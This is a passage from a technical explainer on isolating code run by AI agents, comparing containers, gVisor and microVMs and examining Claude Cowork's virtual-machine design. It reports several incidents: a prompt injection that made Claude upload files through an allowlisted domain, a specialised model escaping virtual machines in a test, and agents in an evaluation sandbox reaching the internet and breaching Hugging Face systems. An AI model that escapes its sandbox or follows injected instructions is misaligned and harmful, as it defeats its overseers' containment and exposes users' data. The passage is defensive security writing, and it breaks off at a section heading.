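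A vendor could let commands on the safe list skip the approval prompt but still run them inside the sandbox. If the list wrongly included an unsafe command, that command would have only the sandbox's permissions. Some commands that need wider access would fail, and the developer would have to approve those individually. This is still better than requiring approval for every Git command, which would interrupt developers constantly.

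#### Limiting the helper programs

The most direct defense is to put helper programs on the host under the same limits as the agent. If the editor's Python extension could write only to the workspace and couldn't use the network, an attacker would gain little from a malicious file that it ran. Cohen calls this the stronger fix for hooks, and it doesn't require anyone to recognize a dangerous file.

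But the people who wrote these helpers assumed their code would have the developer's full access. An extension may need to search the whole disk for installed versions of Python, and a hook's purpose may be to send a message to a colleague. An agent's vendor can restrict its own hooks, but it has less control over extensions and Docker, which other companies make. Running the whole editor inside a container or virtual machine avoids having to deal with each helper separately, but it is more complicated to set up.

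#### Recording what the agent wrote

Cohen and colleagues also want computers to record whether a user, a repository or an agent created each file. If the editor then starts a program from a file that the agent wrote, monitoring software can raise an alarm without needing a list of dangerous filenames. Pillar sells this approach. The record has to survive when a file is copied or renamed. Pillar itself says a host program may pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it, so an alarm that only reports the event would often come too late to prevent the damage, though it would help investigators afterward.

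Research on stopping attacks this way is thin. Rashidi found only one paper on recording and auditing what agents do. That paper's system, Agent-Sentry, compares an agent's actions with a record of normal behavior. It stopped 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks but also blocked about one in 20 harmless runs, which would be a nuisance in daily work. Agent-Sentry tracks actions more than files, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well file records would work.

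Another paper in Rashidi's survey, on a system called YoloFS, proposes that the file system hold an agent's changes in a staging area where the developer can inspect and correct them. If the editor could read only accepted changes, it couldn't run a new settings file before the developer had a chance to review it. But the developer would have to review changes in batches, and a dangerous line is easy to miss in a large batch.

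None of these defenses covers the refund program, the file the developer asked for. An agent wrote it in the workspace, and the shop intends to run it outside the sandbox with the power to pay customers, so someone has to review and test the code first.

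## Containers, gVisor and microVMs: isolating code on a server

A service that runs generated code on its own servers avoids most of these problems, because no editor with a developer's full access reads the agent's files. But programs from many customers may run on the same machine. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat service, claude.ai, on servers, and says the task there is to protect its own infrastructure and its customers from one another.

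Such services mostly choose among three boundaries. A *container* is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. claude.ai uses gVisor. E2B, one of the remote services that work with smolagents, uses Firecracker, a microVM system that Amazon wrote to run its cloud customers' code.

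### Opening one file

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on such a service, and the agent's program opens `returns.csv`. The program makes the same system call each time, but different software handles it:

```
container   program → host kernel → disk
gVisor      program → gVisor's kernel → host kernel → disk
microVM     program → guest kernel → Firecracker → host kernel → disk
```

When a program in a container asks to open a file, the host kernel handles the call directly. It looks for the file in the container's own view of the disk, checks the file's permissions and opens it. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses the same kernel features, so Anthropic advises developers who need kernel-level isolation to use gVisor or a separate virtual machine.

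Many containers also have a *seccomp* filter, which makes the kernel refuse certain system calls. Docker's default filter blocks only about 44 of more than 300. One exploitable flaw in the kernel code that the remaining calls can reach could give an attacker control of the host and every other container on it.

gVisor intercepts the call before it reaches the host kernel. Its own kernel, the *Sentry*, runs as an ordinary program with no special privileges. According to Google Cloud, the Sentry supports most Linux system calls, and its developers chose the Go language because it guards against memory errors. The Sentry looks up `returns.csv` and decides whether the program may open it.

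In gVisor's original design, the Sentry asked a helper process outside the sandbox, the *gofer*, for files. This added significant overhead and brought few benefits when the files were on the same machine (gVisor, 2023). Newer versions let the Sentry open local files itself. This is faster, but the Sentry has to make more kinds of system calls to the host kernel.

To control the host, an attacker first has to take over the Sentry. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* notes that this leaves them in an unprivileged process with its own seccomp filter. They then need a flaw in the host kernel that they can reach through the system calls the filter permits.

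In a microVM, the call goes to a *guest kernel*, a full Linux kernel that serves only this sandbox. If the guest kernel already has the file in memory, it can complete the call without involving the host. Otherwise, it requests blocks by number from its virtual disk. Firecracker, a process on the host that provides the virtual disk, reads those blocks from a disk image. The host kernel never receives the name `returns.csv`.

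A *hypervisor* keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, with help from the processor. Firecracker relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls one sandbox, but needs a flaw in KVM or in Firecracker's virtual devices to get out of it.

There are few such devices to attack. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes leaving out the startup firmware, older hardware and other features of a conventional virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process is still confined by namespaces, a seccomp filter and a limit on processor cores, according to a notice from Firecracker's maintainers archived by Openwall (2022).

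Kata Containers, another open-source project, also runs containers inside small virtual machines. Edera's *CVE-2026-24834* describes a Kata flaw that let a program in a container overwrite files in the virtual machine's disk image and become *root*, the account with full powers, inside that machine. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4, but it gave no access to the host or to other virtual machines.

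All three designs share the processor, the physical memory and at least part of the host kernel. KVM is in that kernel, so a flaw in KVM can break a microVM's isolation. Sandboxes can also slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a test program beside others that kept requesting memory. Containers and gVisor slowed down as they competed for the same kernel *locks*, which let only one process at a time change certain records. Firecracker used the same locks heavily while starting, but it claimed its memory then, so it was barely affected later. These delays can reveal something about a neighbor's activity, but they don't expose a customer's files.

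### How strong are the boundaries in practice?

Google describes gVisor's isolation as similar to a virtual machine's. Edera argues that a boundary made of software is inherently weaker than one that the hardware enforces. Google created gVisor and Edera sells isolation based on virtual machines, so independent measurements are useful here. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products on one server with their default settings. These are the results for three of them:

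| Measurement | Daytona (container) | gVisor | E2B (Firecracker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that the program sees | The host's | gVisor's | Its own Linux kernel |
| System calls that the isolation software may make to the host | No filter | 84 | 55 |
| Checks that leaked details of the host, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The details leaked from Daytona included the exact kernel version and disk serial numbers. An attacker could use the version to look for a flaw in that kernel, and the serial numbers to tell whether two sandboxes are on the same machine.

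The results partly reflect the products' settings. Daytona runs its containers in *privileged* mode, which turns off Docker's usual filter, so an ordinary Docker container would do better. A microVM can also have weak settings. In microsandbox, another product in the study, the process that runs the virtual machine had no seccomp filter.

A short list of system calls limits how much of the kernel an attacker can reach, but not how many flaws that part contains. Developers look for those flaws by *fuzzing*, or feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. gVisor has continuous public fuzzing, which none of the three microVM products had. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. They studied a company running untrusted code on its own server and left out attacks by one customer on another, which are a central concern for claude.ai and E2B.

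### Startup time, memory and speed

Firecracker is designed to provide the isolation of a virtual machine with less startup time and memory overhead. In 2020 Agache and colleagues reported that a microVM could start running an application in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory overhead. One host could create up to 150 microVMs a second.

Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, found that simple system calls in gVisor took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening a file through the gofer could take 216 times as long. The 2023 change removed much of the cause of the slow file opening. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates overhead that its developers can reduce, such as that of a less efficient network system, from overhead inherent in the design. The design adds overhead because every system call must pass through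 an extra layer of software and the Sentry itself needs memory.

More recent measurements cover the whole wait for a usable container. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a study of Edera's own product, gives these times for the alternatives:

| System | Time to start a container |
|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s |

The Firecracker figure is about 19 times the one from 2020 because it includes the time to start a container inside the virtual machine after the machine has booted. Measurements of plain containers also depend on what they include. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found a startup time of about 65 milliseconds using only the low-level program that creates the container, without the rest of Docker. Monty is still much faster, at about a millisecond. For several short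 test functions, starting the container took around 65% of the total time.

An agent's sandbox often needs packages and data as well as a running kernel, and *Readie* (2026) attributes long startup times to loading them. Its proposed system saves a snapshot of memory with the common packages already loaded and starts each new sandbox from that snapshot. On 15,000 scripts, this shortened both the startup and the total run. A company that replaces microVMs with containers to save time may therefore keep most of the delay, because the packages and data still have to load.

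Memory can matter more. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train and test agents. The system creates about three million sandboxes a day on nearly 160 machines. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The machines average about 1.6 TB of memory, which is roughly 0.5 GB per container or 2 GB per microVM. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since DeepSeek uses containers for most software work and microVMs for security tasks. The 2 GB is far above the 5 MB in Firecracker's paper, which counted only the overhead of the virtual machine. A sandbox in use also holds programs, open files and cached data, which stay in memory while the model generates its next action.

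That waiting also makes slower sandboxes easier to tolerate. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's deployment of agents on gVisor, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Reading files in sequence was about 20% to 40% slower. Those agents spent little time on files, but a coding agent that builds a large project opens thousands of them and would be slowed more.

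The choice of isolation method depends partly on who shares the machine. *Tide* (2026) explains that cloud platforms for agents give each agent its own microVM because one host serves many customers. DeepSeek can use containers more freely because its sandboxes all serve a single company.

### A hardened sandbox, line by line

Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages them across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* project adds a standard way to request a sandbox for an agent. It supports gVisor and Kata Containers, so a company can switch between them without rewriting its agent.

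Choosing the boundary is only one line of the configuration. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives an example for code that an agent writes. In shortened form, its main settings are:

```yaml
runtimeClassName: gvisor               # isolated runtime
automountServiceAccountToken: false    # no service credential
runAsNonRoot: true                     # ordinary user account
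readOnlyRootFilesystem: true           # system files can't change
allowPrivilegeEscalation: false        # no gaining new powers
capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}          # no administrator powers
seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault} # filter on system calls
image: python@sha256:<digest>          # exact software version
limits: {cpu: "1", memory: 1Gi, ephemeral-storage: 512Mi}
```

**Isolated runtime.** Without this line, Kubernetes would normally start an ordinary container, and one flaw in the host kernel could be enough for code to escape. With gVisor, an attacker also has to get past the Sentry. On Microsoft's cloud, the operator would change the value to select Kata. Google's cloud offers gVisor as a managed service, but on Amazon's the operator has to install and update gVisor or Kata.

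**No service credential.** Kubernetes normally puts a *token* in each container, a file that works like a password for the cluster's control system. A program that reads the token can use it, without escaping the container, to do anything in the cluster that the token's account is allowed to do, such as starting more containers. The sandbox doesn't need to manage the cluster, so the configuration leaves the token out. Podala Narasimha also recommends a monitor that ends any process trying to open the folder where tokens are usually stored, in case someone mounts one by mistake.

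Running code under an ordinary user account is safer than running it as root, which can change almost any file in the container and use features closed to other accounts. In an ordinary container, root may also be root to the host kernel, so a program that escapes can gain full control of the machine. gVisor and microVMs reduce that danger because root's powers apply to the sandbox's own kernel rather than the host's. Even there, an ordinary account makes it harder for a program to interfere with other software in the same sandbox.

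**A read-only root filesystem** stops the program from replacing Python or changing an installed package, so an injection early in a session can't tamper with the tools that later programs use. The agent still needs somewhere to save its work, so the full configuration gives it a 512 MiB folder called `/workspace`. A program can leave harmful files there, but deleting the sandbox removes them.

**Dropped privileges.** Linux divides root's powers into *capabilities*, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. The `capabilities` line removes them all. Setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops programs such as `sudo` from giving a user more power than the user started with. The seccomp line turns on the default filter for system calls. Daytona's privileged mode reverses most of this with a single setting, which is a good reason to check the configuration of a running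 sandbox as well as the file that requested it.

A container starts from an image, a package with its files and software. People usually refer to images by name and version, but whoever controls the image store can put different contents under the same name. A **pinned image** is identified by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, so a changed image no longer matches. But the sandbox won't receive security fixes until someone approves a new digest.

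**Resource limits.** A program in this sandbox can use one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. Without limits, an endless loop or a memory leak could slow down or crash other customers' sandboxes. With the disk limit, the picture-saving agent in Hugging Face's example would fill only its own disk space.

A separate policy covers the network. Podala Narasimha blocks all connections by default and typically gives sandboxes no access to outside servers. If a task needs the internet, the traffic should go through a proxy that inspects it, and a person should approve the access.

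These are established measures, and the reason for each is clear. But Podala Narasimha didn't test them against the attacks or measure the slowdown, so the paper doesn't show how well they work together. The measures also don't protect the host from the results a sandbox returns, which is how smolagents' remote executors failed.

### One user, one session

A sandbox fills up with files, packages and running processes as an agent works. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry data or harmful files from one user to the next.

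Suppose the shop lets its finance staff and its customers use the same agent, and one sandbox serves them in turn. An employee's session leaves `returns.csv` in the workspace, and the next customer's program can read it. A customer's program could also leave a tampered file that the employee's next program loads. Neither attack crosses the sandbox boundary, so replacing a container with a microVM wouldn't help.

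Deleting the whole sandbox between users is simpler and more reliable than cleaning it, because to clean it the service would have to find everything a program might have changed or left running in the background. This is one reason claude.ai gives each session its own temporary filesystem.

DeepSeek reuses containers for short tasks such as compiling a program, and does what Huang and colleagues call a "best-effort cleanup" after each one. Reusing containers saves startup time, and the tasks all belong to DeepSeek, so there is no other customer's data to steal. A leftover file could still affect the result of a later task.

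A short lifetime helps even when a sandbox has only one user. An injection that changes a file on Monday can influence the agent's work on Friday if the sandbox still exists. A long-running sandbox also gives an attacker more time to look for a flaw. Operators can set a time limit for idle sandboxes, such as the 300 seconds in one of DeepSeek's examples.

Startup time matters more when a system creates so many sandboxes. Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox can keep a *warm pool*, a set of sandboxes that are already running but unused. Each new session takes one from the pool, and when the session ends, the system can delete that sandbox and start a replacement. Google says its managed version provides a sandbox in less than a second this way. The waiting sandboxes use memory, so faster startup requires keeping some capacity idle.

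An agent that starts fresh each time also has no project folder to return to, and Anthropic acknowledges that this limits what Claude can do in claude.ai. A service can save chosen files elsewhere and copy them into the next sandbox. But a saved file can carry an injection, so the service should copy as little as possible and never between users who don't trust each other.

### When the attacker is a capable model

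*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialized for cybersecurity, escaped a conventional virtual machine three times in an August 2026 test by the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain such an agent. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees, writing "It won't work" when he introduces the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026).

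#### Faster patching

Dinaburg's computer ran an older version of Debian, a Linux system that favors stability over new software. Some existing fixes hadn't reached it, partly because nobody had marked them as security fixes. A capable agent can spot such fixes in the public source code and learn from them what flaws remain on machines that haven't installed them, so waiting weeks for a tested update has become riskier.

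Many sandbox products are slow to update the isolation software they are built on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of that software usually had a fix ready by the time a flaw became public, but the products took anywhere from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. The self-hosted edition of E2B had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days. Outsiders can't see which version E2B's cloud service uses.

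Models are also making kernel flaws cheaper to find. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which its software confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 each. All of them could let a program already running on a machine gain more privileges. Untrusted code in an ordinary container can try such flaws directly on the host's kernel, although a seccomp filter may block access to some of them. In a microVM, the same flaw would usually give an attacker control of only the guest.

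Fixing all 948 flaws makes Linux safer, but only on machines that install the patches. Patching also can't stop an attack that uses a flaw nobody has fixed yet. Dinaburg's third test used newly built versions of the virtual machine's software, and the model still escaped.

#### A smaller attack surface

Conventional virtual machines can run many operating systems and imitate many kinds of hardware, including screens and sound cards that an agent running tests on a server rarely needs. Each virtual device adds code that might contain a flaw. According to CyberInsider, Trail of Bits recommends systems designed for isolation, such as Firecracker, along with fewer devices, limited network access, and short runs in fresh environments. OpenAI moved to microVMs after the breach of its evaluation environment in July 2026.

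This should reduce the number of possible escapes without ruling them out. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says that Firecracker provided some containment but that vulnerabilities remained. gVisor shrinks the attack surface in a different way. An operator can run it inside a microVM so that an attacker has to defeat both, but this uses more memory and slows system calls.

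#### Separate hardware

An operator can also plan for an escape by keeping anything valuable off the machine. DeepSeek runs its sandboxes and trains its models on separate servers. The only network path between them runs through a service that handles sandbox requests. An agent that escaped would reach other sandboxes on its machine but would have to break through that service to reach the training servers.

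Giving each customer a separate machine would protect customers from one another too, but it would be expensive, because services save money by putting hundreds or thousands of mostly idle sandboxes on the same server. A company might reserve separate machines for its most sensitive customers, or for models with strong hacking skills, and let ordinary tasks share the rest. Even a separate machine needs network limits, since an agent that controls it can attack any system it can reach.

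#### How far one test can be generalized

Dinaburg tested one developer's computer, which was easier to attack than a well-run cloud server because it ran older software and had some of the processor's security protections turned off. He told the model to escape, started it outside the virtual machine with access to the inside, and let it work for hours. When an attempt crashed the computer, he restarted it, whereas a cloud provider would probably investigate a server that kept crashing. The first of the three escapes was really one of these crashes. The attack reached the host but didn't finish cleanly, and Dinaburg judged that the model would have succeeded with more work.

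The test therefore doesn't measure how likely an escape from claude.ai or E2B is, or how often a model would try to escape while doing ordinary work. But one success is enough to disprove the claim that a virtual machine will always contain a model, and the last escape is harder to dismiss than the others because Dinaburg had already replaced much of the outdated software. The same programs run on many other computers. For a shop whose agent adds up refunds with an ordinary model, a patched gVisor container or microVM is still a reasonable choice. A laboratory testing how well a new model can hack should expect that the model may get out, and decide beforehand what it could reach if it did.

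## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine with limited network access

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 for office workers who don't write software. A user picks a folder and describes a result, such as an expense report made from receipts, and Claude writes and runs programs to produce it. At first, those programs ran only in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

### Why Cowork doesn't ask about commands

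Suppose the shop's bookkeeper asks Cowork to tidy a folder of returns, and Claude wants to run this command, which Anthropic uses as an example:

```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

The command deletes every file whose name ends in `.tmp` in the current folder and all the folders below it. A developer can see that and check whether the current folder is the right one, but the bookkeeper would be guessing, even at the first prompt of the day. Approval fatigue would make things worse.

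Anthropic concluded that the boundary should be "absolute and always-on" when making an exception requires expertise that the typical user lacks. Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox, but the first version of Cowork had no component that could make an exception.

Cowork still asks the user to approve some actions. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude needs permission before it permanently deletes a file. It can also ask before it uses a *connector*, a link to an outside service such as email. The bookkeeper is better able to answer these questions, because judging whether an email should go to a supplier doesn't require programming knowledge.

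### The shared folder

Cowork's virtual machine runs on the hypervisor that comes with the computer's operating system. It has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. Cowork *mounts* the user's chosen folder in the machine, so programs there can work on files that stay on the host. It also mounts Claude's settings folder. The design hides everything else on the computer.

A program that goes wrong can still damage whatever is in the shared folder. Cowork therefore offers three file-access modes:

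| Mode | What programs can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Open files | A program leaks their contents |
| Read-write, no delete | Open, create and change files | A program overwrites good data with bad |
| Read-write | Open, create, change and delete files | A program deletes the only copy |

The bookkeeper could share last year's returns as read-only and let Claude write its report in a separate, empty folder. Companies can also limit which folders employees may share.

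Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two work outside the guest kernel, so they should hold even if an attacker becomes root in the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest kernel, and Anthropic kept them small.

### Keeping keys outside

The user's passwords and keys stay in the host's *keychain*, the operating system's password store. The virtual machine gets a token that works only for the current session and has fewer permissions than the user's login. Anthropic can revoke the token without revoking the user's access. A malicious program that copies the token gets less access than a password would give it, and for a shorter time.

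*A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, by Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, explains that anyone who holds an ordinary key can use it, and that any program in the sandbox can read a key stored in a file or an environment variable. A thief may keep using the key long after the sandbox is gone. Vercel's firewall keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests as they leave, much as Claude Code does when a developer masks a password. A program can still misuse a key that it can't copy, as Vercel's *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* acknowledges, so the shop's payment service needs to keep its limits on refunds.

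The software that adds the key also has to send it to the right place. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw that Docker has fixed in its sandbox product. After a user approved a kit of agent software from another developer, a malicious update to that kit could redirect the user's keys to an attacker.

Connectors raise a similar problem because they give Claude access to something outside the virtual machine. Anthropic tells users that isolation protects their computer but doesn't change what Claude can do with the access they have granted. If the bookkeeper connects an email account, Claude can send a bad email even when the isolation works as intended.

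Users can set a connector's tool to "Always ask", but this covers only that tool, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. Auto mode, which removes many of the prompts, is also becoming the default on most plans, as in Claude Code.

### Where to put the agent loop

A developer who sandboxes an agent has to decide whether the agent loop goes inside too. Hugging Face compares the two layouts in its smolagents guide:

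```
code only      agent loop → [ sandbox: program ]
whole agent    [ sandbox: agent loop → program ]
```

Sandboxing only the code takes a single setting, and the developer's keys never have to enter the sandbox. But data has to pass back and forth between the program and the loop, which is how the pickle flaw put the host at risk. This layout also doesn't support programs that hand work to other agents, because those agents have to call a model and the sandbox has no key for that.

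Sandboxing the whole agent solves that problem and also isolates the agent's tools. It takes more work to set up, and the model key may have to be placed inside the sandbox. In Hugging Face's example, the developer passes an access token into the container, so a program that escapes the restricted interpreter inside the container could read the token. For most simple agents, Hugging Face recommends sandboxing only the code.

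LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes the same choice. It adds that a loop outside the sandbox is easier to update, while running the loop inside is more like running it on a developer's own computer, with the agent on the same machine as its files and tools.

#### Cowork's loop moves out

Cowork started with the whole agent inside the virtual machine. Using a limited session token as the key inside the machine reduced the main drawback of that layout. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find out what was wrong.

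Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that if the virtual machine won't start, Claude can now still answer the user, work on files in connected folders and fetch web pages, but any attempt to run code returns "workspace unavailable". This is safer than Claude Code's default, which is to run commands unsandboxed when part of the sandbox is missing.

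The virtual machine still controls the files and network that Claude's code can use, which is why Anthropic says the move had little effect on security. But the loop's own tools now read and write files and fetch pages from the host, where the hypervisor doesn't contain them. Anthropic's application checks each request against the user's connected folders and the company's network settings. A mistake in those checks could expose any file that the user can open.

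The tradeoff is still reasonable. A tool that reads a named file does only one thing, so its programmers can test the check on it far more thoroughly than anyone can test an arbitrary program. But in Anthropic's experience, standard parts such as hypervisors have held up while the parts it built itself have failed, and the new arrangement relies more on the parts it built.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to work with a database or another program on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, and a company can turn them off on the computers it manages.

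#### From the desktop to the cloud

The virtual machine didn't always confine code to the shared folder. According to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, researchers at Accomplish AI showed in July 2026 that a local Cowork session could reach files across a Mac, and Anthropic responded by making cloud sessions the default, which left people who still ran Cowork locally exposed. Lovejoy (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files* that about half a million Mac users had run sessions open to the attack.

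Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the cloud version, in which the agent loop and the code run together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. This version therefore returns to the whole-agent layout. The only credentials in the sandbox are session tokens that expire within hours. Anthropic's servers make the connector calls from outside the sandbox, so the keys to a user's email never enter it.

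When a cloud session needs a file from the user's computer, it requests it from the Claude desktop app. The app provides files only from folders the user has connected and checks each request against the user's permissions. If the app is closed, the session can't reach the computer.

An attacker who escaped this sandbox would reach one of Anthropic's servers instead of the bookkeeper's laptop. But any local file that Claude opens has to go to those servers, which a company may not want if it chose Cowork to keep its files on its own computers.

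### Files that left through a permitted address

Like Claude Code's sandbox, Cowork uses a proxy that checks each request's destination against an allowlist of domains. Anthropic's service had to be on the list because Cowork has to call the model to work.

Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that this permission was enough to steal files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a prompt injection that made Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the attack a "creative workaround".

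The attack worked because Anthropic's service does more than run the model. Customers can also store files there, and each request carries a key that identifies the customer's account. The proxy checked only the destination. For the bookkeeper, whose shared folder contains `returns.csv`, the difference looks like this:

| Request from the virtual machine | Account | Original filter | Repaired filter |
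|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the next step | The bookkeeper's session | Allows it | Allows it |
| Send `returns.csv` to Anthropic's file storage | Another customer's | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Send `returns.csv` to an unknown server | None | Refuses it | Refuses it |

The virtual machine worked as intended throughout, and no program escaped from it or opened a file outside the shared folder. The proxy also applied its rule correctly, but the rule was based on the assumption that data sent to Anthropic would stay with the user who sent it.

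According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor said that the same weakness became known in Claude Code in October 2025, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. Anthropic had also advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files. This advice is hard to follow because Cowork is meant for working on one's own documents, and most of the bookkeeper's are sensitive.

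#### Checking whose request it is

Apostol (2026) reported that week, in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, that Anthropic had begun to update the virtual machine. The fix is a second proxy, inside the machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. It lets a request through only if it carries the session token that this machine received when it started, so it blocks requests that use anyone else's key, even a valid one. The proxy also blocks settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from somewhere else.

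This check runs inside the machine, even though Anthropic runs the service at the other end, because only the machine can identify which session a request came from. The attacker's account is a real account with a working key, so an upload from the bookkeeper's machine looks the same to the server as any other customer's upload.

A program that became root in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a proxy running there. Cloud sessions avoid this risk by sending all traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which code in the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass.

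### Permitting a domain permits everything it offers

Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the domain offers. It had thought of the list as places Claude could connect to, and had allowed its own domain so that Claude could call the model. This also allowed uploads to any customer's file storage.

Other commonly allowed domains are at least as risky. Pluto Security's analysis of Cowork's defenses found that the company plans allowed a small set of domains, including GitHub and the main package services for Python and JavaScript. An agent needs these to download code, but people also use them to publish it. In July 2026, a package service gave OpenAI's test models a way to reach the internet.

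The identity check is hard to extend to these services. Anthropic issues the session token, so its proxy can recognize the right one. To protect a GitHub connection the same way, the proxy would need a list of the user's GitHub accounts, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

Another approach is to permit particular requests instead of whole domains. Vercel's firewall can match a request's path, method and headers as well as the server's name. In simplified form, the shop's rules might be:

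```
allow  GET   packages.example/reporting/*
allow  POST  refunds.example/pay      (add the shop's key)
deny   everything else
```

`GET` normally asks a server for data and `POST` sends data to it. These rules let the agent download the reporting package but not publish a package of its own. The payment key goes only to the address for paying refunds, so a program can't use it to change the shop's bank details.

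Whoever writes rules like these has to learn what each service's addresses do and revise the rules when the service changes. The firewall also has to decrypt the traffic to see more than the server's name. Even a download can leak a little data, because the request's address can contain it, though a narrow path leaves less room.

An approved server can also pass information on. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), the security startup AIR reported in October 2026 that data could leave Vercel Sandbox through the way approved servers handle digital certificates. AIR says Vercel asked for time because it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw. A filter on the sandbox's own connections is unlikely to catch such a leak, since the sandbox never contacts the attacker's server.

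Allowing no connections is the only complete answer, and Anthropic makes that the default for its Enterprise customers. Many office tasks need only the files in the folder. But Pluto Security notes that Cowork's web search bypasses all of the machine's network filters, so Claude could still read a prompt injection on a web page. If the bookkeeper has also connected an email account, the injection could make Claude send data out through it.

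The model can't be relied on to detect the attack, just as it couldn't be when an employee pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Anthropic says that in both cases there was nothing unusual about the request for the model's defenses to detect.

### What security software can't see

Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they open and which servers they contact, and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing.

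The hypervisor that isolates Claude's programs also hides them from security software on the host. On the bookkeeper's computer, the virtual machine appears to EDR software as one large process. If a program inside searches every document for bank details, the EDR software can't detect the program or distinguish its search from ordinary work. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, runs commands as ordinary processes on the host, where EDR software can monitor them.

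This matters most once an attacker is already on the computer. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (July 2026) covered a report by the security company Armadin. According to the report, someone who could already run code on a Windows computer could take control inside Cowork's virtual machine and lift its network limits. Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already have access to the host. That is fair, since the boundary exists to protect the host from Claude, but an intruder might still value a place to work that a company's security software can't inspect.

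Anthropic instead lets administrators export logs of Cowork's activity in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. In earlier documentation for the desktop version, Anthropic said that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. The Compliance API now includes that activity.

Investigators can use logs to reconstruct what happened, but Anthropic concedes that retrieving them afterward isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs also may not reveal an attack. If a prompt injection causes Claude to send data through an approved tool, the log shows a successful call that Claude had permission to make.

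Moving the agent loop to the host probably restored some visibility, since the loop's file tools and the local MCP servers now run where EDR software can monitor them. Cloud sessions remove that visibility because the work happens on Anthropic's servers. A company's EDR software may detect the desktop app opening `returns.csv`, but it can't monitor what Claude does with the file afterward. Anthropic advises companies that depend on this monitoring to plan for the gap before they adopt Cowork.

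## OpenAI's evaluation environment: the July 2026 breach

AI companies test how well a new model can hack before they decide how to release it. The sandbox for such a test has to contain the model even if it turns out to be very good at hacking. OpenAI's sandbox failed to do this in July 2026, when agents taking a hacking test found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They reached the internet through that service and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the company that makes smolagents.

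According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The intended design

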